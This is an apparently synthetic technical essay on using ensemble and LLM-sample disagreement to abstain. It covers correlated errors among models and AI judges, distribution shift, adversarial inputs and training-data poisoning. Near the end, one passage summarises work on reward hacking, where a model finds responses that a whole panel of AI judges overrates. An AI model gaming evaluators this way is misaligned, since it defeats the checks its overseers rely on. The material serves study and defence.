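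A simple case shows what this share means for abstaining. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model is wrong with probability e on a given question. Its average squared error is 2e, of which 2e² is squared bias and 2e(1 − e) is variance. Here are two invented models that are each wrong 20% of the time over 100 questions:

| Where the mistakes fall | Variance share of the error | Mistakes on questions that split the samples |
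|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on 20 questions | 0% | None |
| Wrong 40% of the time on 50 questions | 60% | All |

Abstaining on disagreement can't remove any of the first model's mistakes, but it could remove all of the second's. Voting would also remove all of the second model's mistakes, because its most common answer is always right. A high variance share doesn't guarantee that the most common answer is right. If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, variance makes up 40% of its squared error on that question, but the majority vote is still wrong.

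Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer, and most of it on the questions that took the longest reasoning. Among answers to the same question, longer-than-usual ones had a much higher variance share than shorter ones, though accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their variance share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

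They also drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

These results suggest that disagreement between samples should catch a larger share of a model's mistakes when a question needs long reasoning. They don't show how much abstaining would help, because the researchers didn't test abstaining and measured losses other than right-or-wrong loss. The researchers also assumed the labels contain no noise, so any mistake in the answer key counts as bias.

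### How often agreeing samples are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) directly tested whether answers that agree are correct. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions, 265,000 in total. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

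Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the rank correlation between the majority share and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Votes with more agreement were right more often in every combination, but the relation was weak, especially on GPQA, where no correlation exceeded 0.38.

The table shows the GPQA results with a threshold of 0.80 on the majority share. The sets of questions differ slightly between some rows.

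| Model | Vote error, all questions | Coverage | Vote error, retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Abstaining on 23% of the questions lowers the error rate of GPT-4.1's vote only from 52% to 48%. The vote was therefore wrong on about 65% of the abstained questions, since 0.77 × 48% + 0.23 × 65% ≈ 52%. It was wrong more often where agreement was low, but most of its errors were on questions with high agreement.

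If an abstention counts as 0.30 of a mistake, the total for 100 questions is 52 when the model answers them all and about 44 when it abstains below the threshold (37 from mistakes and 7 from abstentions). Abstaining on every question would bring the total down to 30, so at that weight this model shouldn't answer GPQA questions.

GPT-4.1 had the highest average majority share of the three models, 0.89, but was no more accurate than the mini version. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

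GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models. Ding also drew ten answers from each of three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. The same threshold would lower Claude Opus 4.7's vote error from 42% to 36%, at 88% coverage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 37% to 20%. With about 42 questions retained for Opus, the 95% interval around its 36% error is roughly 23% to 51%. These results are too uncertain to show how well agreement works in general, so an organisation should measure it on the model it uses.

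### Why samples agree on wrong answers

On 28% of the GPQA questions that people tried with GPT-4.1, everyone who tried the question got a confident mistake, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. Each person wrote a different prompt, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain these mistakes.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to ask how much of the agreement comes from a fixed preference for one wrong answer. For each wrong vote, they estimated the model's preferences on that question from other people's runs. They then simulated independent samples from those preferences and measured how strongly the simulated wrong votes agreed.

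The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced practically all of the agreement on both datasets for five newer models with publicly available weights, which were run four times on each question with one fixed prompt. A stable preference, which is bias in the sense used here, is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement on wrong answers. Drawing more samples would only measure that preference more precisely.

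The unexplained part on AIME may come from differences between people's prompts. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulation produced more agreement than the real data showed. The comparison can't separate the effects of the prompts and the models, because the five newer models all received the fixed prompt.

Some of the preference comes from the position of the answers rather than their content. Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's vote stayed with the same answer on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options before each sample should turn agreement based on position into disagreement, with almost no extra computation.

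A rule that decides when to stop sampling can't detect bias either. The rule in *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws samples until there is a clear gap between the two most common answers, and declines to answer if the sampling budget is too small to establish one. The paper proves that, with two possible answers, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples that minimum. With Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, the rule declined to answer about half of the questions in a mathematics dataset and was right on 82.5% of the rest. The paper's guarantees are about finding the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles have the same limitation.

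### A formula for unanimous mistakes in a panel

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives how often every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer. No threshold on agreement can remove these mistakes, so Liu calls their share of all questions the shared-error floor. The simplest version of the formula uses four numbers:

- **a** is the members' average accuracy.
- **ρ** is the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions.
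- **s** is the probability that a member who is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others.
- **M** is the number of members.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Give each question its own probability p that a member answers it correctly. Across questions, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its mean is a, and the number k = 1/ρ − 1 sets its spread. A high correlation makes k small, which puts most questions near p = 0 or p = 1, so members tend to be right or wrong together.
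2. On a given question, members err independently, so all M of them err with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives a product of M fractions, ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1.
3. Each wrong member gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, so all M of them do so with probability s^M.
4. Multiply the two results:

floor = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0, …, M − 1.

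For four members with an average accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3, k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.7. The first fraction is then 0.30, the probability that the first member errs. The other three are 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69, the probabilities that the second, third and fourth members err when all the members before them have erred. The product, the probability that all four err, is 6.6%, compared with 0.8% for members that err independently.

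If s is 0.5, the floor is 0.5⁴ × 6.6%, or about 0.4%. If s is 0.9, it is about 4.3%.

The floor is a share of all questions, so the error rate on the retained set is higher. For a panel that answers only when unanimous, that error rate is the floor divided by the coverage. The probability that all four members are right is the same product with a in place of 1 − a, or 40.3%.

| Members M | Shared-mistake probability s | Floor | Coverage if unanimity is required | Retained error |
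|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 41% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4.3% | 45% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 29% | 3.8% |

This version of the formula assumes that s is the same for every question, so it can underestimate the floor. Suppose s is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half, regardless of difficulty. The average is still 0.5, but the floor for four members is 2.2% instead of 0.4%, because nearly all the unanimous mistakes come from the questions where s is 0.9, which have a tempting wrong answer. Adding members also helps less on those questions than the average s suggests.

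It also assumes that only one wrong answer is common among members. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, this assumption led to a predicted floor of 41%, but the measured floor was 14.3%. Liu therefore replaced s^M with a sum over several common wrong answers, s₁^M + s₂^M + …, which predicted 15.5%. Across seven datasets, the improved predictions differed from the measured floors by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

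Estimating a, ρ and s requires labelled questions, and anyone who has the labels and the panel's answers can count the unanimous mistakes directly. The formula is more useful for predicting what would happen if the panel had more members or members with less correlated errors.

### Measured floors

Liu measured the floor for a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, while MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain harder ones.

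| Dataset | Questions | Vote error, all | Coverage, unanimous | Vote error, unanimous | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.4% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 26.6% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 63.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
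| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 54.2% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring unanimity lowered the vote error on every dataset, often by a lot, but unanimous answers can still be unreliable when the floor is low. GPQA has a lower floor than OlympiadBench, yet its unanimous votes were wrong three times as often. This is because the panel was unanimous on only 26 GPQA questions and wrong on six of them.

The zero error rates on AIME come from 16 unanimous votes, ten from one year and six from the other. With no mistakes in 16 votes, the 95% Wilson interval extends to 19%, so the true error rate on unanimous AIME votes could be well above zero.

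Grading may also distort the GPQA figures. Liu inspected the six unanimous answers marked wrong and found that two were correct but in a form the grading program didn't recognise. In one of the four real mistakes, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The panel was right on 37% of GPQA questions, whereas Ding found that a vote among repeated samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members, was right on 63% of a smaller set. Differences in prompts or grading probably explain part of that gap.

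Written answers need a rule for deciding when two of them agree. Liu had four models write programs for 164 tasks, ran the programs for each task on the same inputs, and counted two programs as agreeing if all their outputs matched. On the 147 tasks where all four programs agreed, 95.2% of the panel's choices passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% on the other 17.

### How often different models make the same mistake

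Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
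| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These rates help show which values of s are realistic. In the simplest version of the panel formula, two wrong members agree with probability s², so the rates correspond to an s of about 0.77 on Helm and 0.65 on HuggingFace. Four wrong members would all give the same answer about 36% of the time on Helm and 18% on HuggingFace.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even across companies, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

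Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons from the RewardBench dataset. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

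With two options, all wrong judges give the same answer, so s is 1. With a = 0.92, ρ = 0.56 and M = 3, the panel formula gives a floor of 3.5%, compared with 0.05% for independent judges. It predicts a vote error of 7.2%, close to the 6.7% Hossain and colleagues measured. If the formula is right, requiring unanimity would lower the vote error to about 4% at 90% coverage.

Wrong labels could explain much of this correlation. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong, and the judges really err on 3.3% of comparisons, independently. When a label is wrong, nearly all the judges would appear to err. Each judge would then have a measured accuracy of 92%, the correlation between two judges' errors would be 0.56, and two judges would appear to err together 7.5 times as often as chance predicts. These are almost exactly the reported figures.

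This shows that a small number of wrong labels would be enough, not that RewardBench has that many. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used ten weaker judges, which were wrong on well over a third of comparisons. A few wrong labels have much less effect on judges that make so many mistakes of their own. The labels are therefore worth rechecking before anyone measures the correlation between accurate models.

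Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the correlation between their errors but didn't produce the most accurate vote. On the same comparisons, the errors of the most capable judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller models. A panel of six capable judges and the five smaller ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

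### When the best member beats the vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since each of those would count as 100% agreement.

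The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help and that improving reliability requires better models or giving models access to legal sources. Their figures support this for someone who already knows which model is best. But the average model was right on only about 74.6% of the questions, so the vote beat a model chosen at random by about 10 percentage points on average.

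They didn't test abstaining, but their counts limit how high the error could be if the panel answered only when unanimous. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five, so at most five of the unanimous votes can be wrong. Requiring unanimity would therefore lower the vote's error from 15.7% to at most 5%, at a coverage of about a third. The panel can also help decide when to trust Gemini, its best member, even though Gemini alone makes fewer errors than the vote. Gemini's answer matches the vote whenever the panel is unanimous, so keeping only those answers would lower Gemini's error from 9.5% to at most 5%.

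Some of the questions that nearly every model missed were also unfair. Several asked about a document that the prompt didn't include, and one of the hardest had an error in an answer option.

### Panels compared with repeated samples

Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve candidate answers to each question, then compared two ways of choosing one. Liu found that choosing the candidate that the most panel members agreed with, after they had solved the question themselves, worked better than choosing the most common answer among the twelve.

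| Dataset | Most common of the twelve | Chosen by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% right | 56.7% right |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% right | 72.6% right |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% right | 46.2% right |
| GPQA | 33.3% right | 35.9% right |

The difference on GPQA could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the panel if its other members are better at these questions than Qwen3-235B. A fairer test compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each model in the panel, so that average accuracy was equal. The panels' votes were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

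This advantage is compatible with the evidence that models share mistakes, because repeated samples of one model share even more. Kim and colleagues and Manrique and colleagues found that different models share far more wrong answers than chance would produce. In Liu's comparison of panels with repeated samples, the average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. For four members with an accuracy of 0.7 and an s of 0.9, lowering the correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 reduces the floor from 12.0% to 7.5%, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the unanimous mistakes in place.

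A method that votes more accurately can still be worse at showing when to abstain. In the test with equal accuracy on AIME 2024, Liu also measured the chance that a correct vote had more agreement than a wrong one. Panels gave more right answers than repeated samples, but this chance was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for panels, so their agreement was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The test had only 30 questions, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

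None of these experiments compares panels with repeated samples on retained error at the same coverage and cost. An organisation would have to compare them on its own labelled questions, along with a score that combines both kinds of disagreement.

When a small panel disagrees, a system can also query more models before abstaining. Liu had two models answer every question and queried two more only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per question instead of four. On GPQA, it also matched the full panel, but the first two models disagreed on 70% of the questions, so the average rose to 3.4 answers. This method can't correct a mistake that the first two models share, because it queries the other two only after a disagreement.

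## Inputs that have shifted or been chosen by an attacker

A bank that sets its threshold using last year's applicants will apply it to next year's, who may have different jobs and debts. Some may write their applications to fool the model. The limits on a randomly drawn ensemble member's error apply to each example separately, so they hold for any mixture of examples.

But the draw must be independent of the input. An attacker who knows which model the bank deployed could find an application that this model and few others misclassify. The deployed model is then certain to be wrong, even if 99 of 100 members are right.

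Anything the bank measured on old cases can change. Suppose member error was 17% and the average minority share on the abstained set was 32%, which guaranteed that abstaining lowered member error. In a recession, member error could double to 34% while the votes stayed the same. Members would still err on at least 32% of the abstained cases, but because 32% is below the new average, abstaining would no longer be guaranteed to lower member error. The vote's error at each majority share and the coverage at a given threshold can also change.

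Votes depend only on the inputs. If applicants look the same as before but default more often, every majority share stays the same, so disagreement doesn't reveal the change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes such a case in air-quality data, where true values began falling outside a model's predicted ranges in the first weeks of use and continued to do so. It concludes that detecting this kind of change requires labels.

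A rise in disagreement raises the minimum possible error rate, because the members' average error is at least the average minority share. If that share rises from 5% to 20%, members must now be wrong on at least 20% of cases on average. Their error can also rise while the share stays at 5%.

### Estimating error on new data from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated neural networks' accuracy on new, unlabeled data. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on the old data and on the new data, then plotted one rate against the other after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both. On many datasets the pairs fell close to a straight line. When they did, the accuracies of individual networks, plotted the same way, gave nearly the same line.

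The agreement line needs no labels from the new data, so it can convert a known accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data. On satellite images from later years and other regions, the line was

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = 0.954 × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) − 0.121.

For a network with 60% accuracy on the old images, this predicts 54.8% on the new ones, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%. Where the pattern held, the estimates were within about two percentage points on average.

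The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models. They also failed to match on tissue images from a new hospital and on photographs from new wildlife cameras, where the agreement points were widely scattered. A user can see this scatter without labels, so it can serve as a warning not to trust the estimate.

*ODP-Bench* tested the method more widely, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracies was above 0.7 on 20 datasets and negative on two.

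| New data | What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A repeat of the original collection of photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to the images | 0.991 |
| iWildCam | Location of the cameras | 0.508 |
| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that an earlier model had misclassified | 0.197 |
| CheXpert | Only the group of patients that models handled worst | −0.530 |
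| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | −0.637 |

A negative correlation means the models with the highest predicted accuracy tended to have the lowest true accuracy. A bank choosing a model by its predicted accuracy would do better to choose at random. The paper suggests that misleading clues explain the failures on particular groups of people. For example, models trained on mostly blond women and dark-haired men confidently label blond men as not blond.

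Even a correlation of 0.996 applies only to whole models, so it can help a bank estimate its overall error on new applicants but not choose which applicants to abstain on.

### An old threshold on new cases

To test what happens to individual cases when the data change, Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid ensemble, which recommends for or against a biopsy, to a second set of images without adjusting anything. The ensemble sent an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if their average probability was in a middle range. The table shows one of the policies they tried, designed to let 80% of images pass the disagreement test.

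| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Error if the ensemble labels every image | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Error on the images it keeps | 4.7% | 36.6% |

On the original images, abstaining cut the error rate by more than half. On the new images, the ensemble abstained twice as often, and its error rate was 3.4 points higher on the images it kept than on the full set. That difference could be due to chance, so the rule was probably about as good as abstaining at random.

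Part of the rise comes from the mix of patients, because 62% of the new images showed benign nodules, compared with 29% of the originals. If the ensemble had treated benign and malignant nodules as before, the new mix would have raised its retained error from 4.7% to about 12%. The rest must have come from differences in the images or in how people prepared them.

Under a stricter policy, the ensemble did better but answered few cases. Half of the images should have passed the disagreement test, but only 20.5% did. After the probability test, the ensemble kept 100 of the 614 images and was wrong on 22 of them. This 22% error rate is clearly better than 33.2%, but far from the policy's target of 95% correct biopsy recommendations.

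Disagreement can still rank cases usefully when its old threshold no longer works. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, an ensemble of networks ranked its errors correctly under severe shift but underestimated their size. A bank with such an ensemble could keep it and use new labels to reset the threshold. Without new labels, a method can give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. One such method in the benchmark abstained on up to 76% of cases because too few old cases were similar enough.

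The mix of questions can also change how reliable agreement between language models is. Of the six GPQA questions on which Liu's panel of four models was unanimous but marked wrong, three were in chemistry, three in physics and none in biology. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but someone who had tested the panel only on the biology questions would have found no unanimous mistakes, and could have trusted its agreement too much in chemistry and physics.

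### Members can be wrong together far from the training data

Models of the same type may not disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, even though the training data doesn't determine their answers there, because they often extrapolate in the same way. Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and outside the training data they continue the last piece indefinitely.

Suppose several networks learn to predict x² from examples with x between −1 and 4. At x = 4 the curve has a height of 16 and a slope of 8, and each network's predictions continue from there in a straight line with a slope between 7.5 and 8. At x = 10 the networks predict between 61 and 64, but the right answer is 100. If the task were to say whether the value exceeds 80, they would all give the same wrong answer.

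Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found this kind of failure with a wave-like function. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer with certainty 56.3% of the questions far from the training data. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions. A score based on distance from the training data marked them as the most uncertain, so a system using it would have abstained on the questions that the data had settled. This was one constructed example, but it shows that adding a distance check doesn't necessarily repair an ensemble.

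Training choices affect how often members make the same mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of networks on different parts of a dataset. Some pairs ended in the same "basin", meaning that the loss rose little along the straight line between their weights. Those pairs made the same mistakes more often than pairs in different basins. Different starting weights therefore make disagreement more likely to expose a mistake, though they can't help if networks in every basin give the same wrong answer.

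Rabanser and Papernot found that the more severely they damaged CIFAR-10 images, the further abstaining fell short of the ideal. The same happened on tissue images from a new hospital. In both cases, the images the models still classified were no longer reliably the easy ones.

### Why an input that fools one model often fools others

Models trained on similar data learn many of the same cues. An attacker who changes a cue that every member relies on can move all of their answers together, even without access to most of the members. An input that exploits one member's quirk would change only that member's answer.

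A simple model shows what this does to agreement. Suppose each member adds up its evidence for the right label and chooses that label if the total is above zero. The total has a shared part, which is the same for every member, and an individual part, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change only the shared part. With a threshold of 0.854, a large ensemble behaves as follows:

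| Shared evidence for the right label | Members that are right | Majority share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.977 | Right label |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.841 | Abstains |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | Abstains |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.841 | Abstains |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.977 | Wrong label |

A strong enough attack makes nearly all of an ensemble's members switch from the right answer to the same wrong one. Disagreement can therefore be used to detect only attacks that change some of the members' votes and leave the rest as they were.

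*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies similar reasoning to panels of AI judges that score a model's responses. It divides each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part, and shows that disagreement reveals only the individual part. A model that searches many responses for the highest score may find one that all the judges overrate. The paper concludes that the judges' scores can't reveal such a shared error without an outside check or further assumptions.

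The ImageNet-A result gives some evidence, although its images are real, unaltered photographs. They were chosen because they had fooled one model, and agreement on them was a poor guide to which other models would do well. Deliberate attacks could be harder still, because an attacker can target the whole ensemble.

### An attacker can aim for abstention

In the same simple model, an attacker who starts from a shared evidence of 2 must lower it by about 3.05 to get a wrong label, but by only 0.95 to make the ensemble abstain. With a lower threshold of 0.75, these figures become 2.67 and 1.33. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to force a mistake but easier to force an abstention.

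An attacker who forces an ensemble to abstain can create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose a bank's ensemble normally abstains on 200 applications a week, and its staff can review exactly that many. If an attacker submits 300 more applications on which the ensemble's members disagree, the total rises to 500. If staff choose applications from the queue at random, they will review on average only 40% of the genuine ones that week.

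The retained error doesn't change during such an attack, so a bank that monitors only that figure would miss the attack. The bank might also lower the threshold to shorten the queue, and the ensemble would then label genuine cases on which its vote is less reliable. The bank would do better to monitor coverage as well, and to reserve some review time for applicants it can identify.

### Abstain wherever a consistent classifier disagrees

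A system that answers only when every classifier consistent with the labelled data agrees can avoid mistakes even when an attacker chooses the inputs. The inputs on which at least two of these classifiers differ are called the disagreement region.

Take inputs between 0 and 1, and classifiers that give label 1 to every input at or above some cut-off and label 0 to the rest. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.68, which the learner doesn't know. Each labelled example can rule out some cut-offs:

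| New example | Its label | Disagreement region | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |

The learner learns nothing from the example at 0.2, because every remaining cut-off already gave that example label 0. After the last example, the learner answers on every input except those between 0.5 and 0.7. Its answers can't be wrong, because the true cut-off is always among those that remain.

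With n examples drawn uniformly at random, the region has an average width of about 2/(n + 1), or 2% for 99 examples, so the learner would abstain on about 2% of new inputs drawn the same way. But if new inputs all fall between 0.5 and 0.7, the learner in the table abstains on every one. The learner makes no mistakes whatever the inputs, but a change in the inputs can reduce the share it answers.

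The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **Some classifier in the class is right about every input, old and new.** Suppose the true rule gives label 1 only between 0.68 and 0.95. Every example in the table still fits, but all the consistent cut-offs give 0.97 the wrong label. No test on the old examples would reveal this.
- **The labels are right.** If someone wrongly records an input of 0.4 as label 1 straight after the first example, the region shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.4. Every remaining cut-off then gives label 1 to inputs between 0.4 and 0.68, all of them wrongly.
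- **The comparison includes every consistent classifier.** An ordinary ensemble is only a sample of them. After the last example in the table, its members might all place the cut-off between 0.58 and 0.62. They would then agree on label 1 for an input of 0.65, where the right label is 0.

As Rabanser and Papernot recount, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how well abstaining can work in this setting. If the labels have no noise and the class of classifiers the learner chooses from includes the right one, the learner can approach the ideal trade-off between accuracy and coverage as it gets more data. Without those assumptions, the theory compares the learner with the best classifier in the class, which may be far from ideal.

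A learner that must make no mistakes can have to abstain many times. Balsubramani describes one that starts with a finite list of candidates, one of which is always right, and sees the true label after each abstention. Each abstention eliminates at least one candidate, so with 1,000 candidates it abstains at most 999 times. Another version is allowed up to k mistakes and follows the majority when few enough candidates disagree. With H candidates, it abstains at most (k + 1) × H^(1/(k + 1)) times. For 1,000 candidates, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 999 to 63. Both limits hold even if an attacker chooses every input.

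*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of guarantee to a learner that has labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. The method makes few mistakes on the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs like the training data. The main result requires the true classifier to belong to a class with limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination (1 for cut-offs on a line). The method may abstain on every input that an attacker chose, so an attacker can still fill a review queue.

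### Attackers who add correctly labelled examples

In another setting, the learner receives one input at a time and sees the correct label after each. An attacker can insert any number of inputs but can't falsify their labels, and the learner never finds out which inputs were genuine. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed this setting in 2023, and Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected errors in their proofs. The learner's score counts all its mistakes, but it counts abstentions only on genuine inputs.

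In the cut-off example, a learner that must always answer can make an unlimited number of mistakes in the worst case, while one that abstains in the disagreement region makes none and rarely abstains on genuine inputs. The t-th genuine input can fall in the region only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier genuine input on the same side. At most two of the t inputs can be the closest on their side, so the chance is at most 2/t. Correctly labelled insertions can only shrink the region. Adding these chances over 1,000 genuine inputs gives at most about 14 abstentions on average, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

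Noisy labels make this harder, because a single label can no longer rule out a cut-off. Heinzler extended the approach to labels that are randomly reversed, and proved limits on the expected numbers of mistakes and abstentions. The proof covers only cut-offs on an interval, so it doesn't yet apply to the decision trees or neural networks in a typical ensemble.

The assumption that abstaining on inserted inputs carries no penalty is also generous. It suits a spam filter that can leave suspicious messages unanswered, but not a bank whose staff must read every doubtful application, including the attacker's.

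### Voting over separate parts of the training data

An attacker may instead poison the training data by adding harmful cases, possibly with false labels. One defence divides the training cases into separate parts and trains one member on each. A fixed calculation on each case determines its part, so adding a case can't move the others. Training on the same part must also always produce the same member.

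Each added or removed case then affects only one member. If an attacker adds or removes r cases, at most r votes change, and each changed vote narrows the gap between the top two labels by at most 2. The winner therefore can't change if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2r.

With 101 members and two labels, this gives:

| Vote | Cases an attacker can add or remove without changing the winner |
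|---|---|
| 51–50 | 0 |
| 61–40 | 10 |
| 87–14 | 36 |
| 101–0 | 50 |

Ordinary bagging has no such protection, because each case appears in about 63% of the resamples and could affect that many members.

The certificate shows that poisoning can't change the winning label, but the label may still be wrong. If all 101 members misjudge self-employed applicants in the same way, their unanimous mistake gets the strongest certificate. Dividing the data can also make such mistakes more common, because each member learns from only about 99 of the 10,000 cases. The certificate also doesn't cover changes an attacker makes to the applicant's own record rather than to the training data.

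Abstaining changes how much poisoning an attacker needs. Suppose the vote is 87–14 for the right label, and the ensemble requires 87 votes to answer. Without abstention, an attacker would have to change 37 votes to get the wrong label. With it, the attacker would have to change 73, because the wrong label would also need 87 votes. But changing one vote is enough to make the ensemble abstain.
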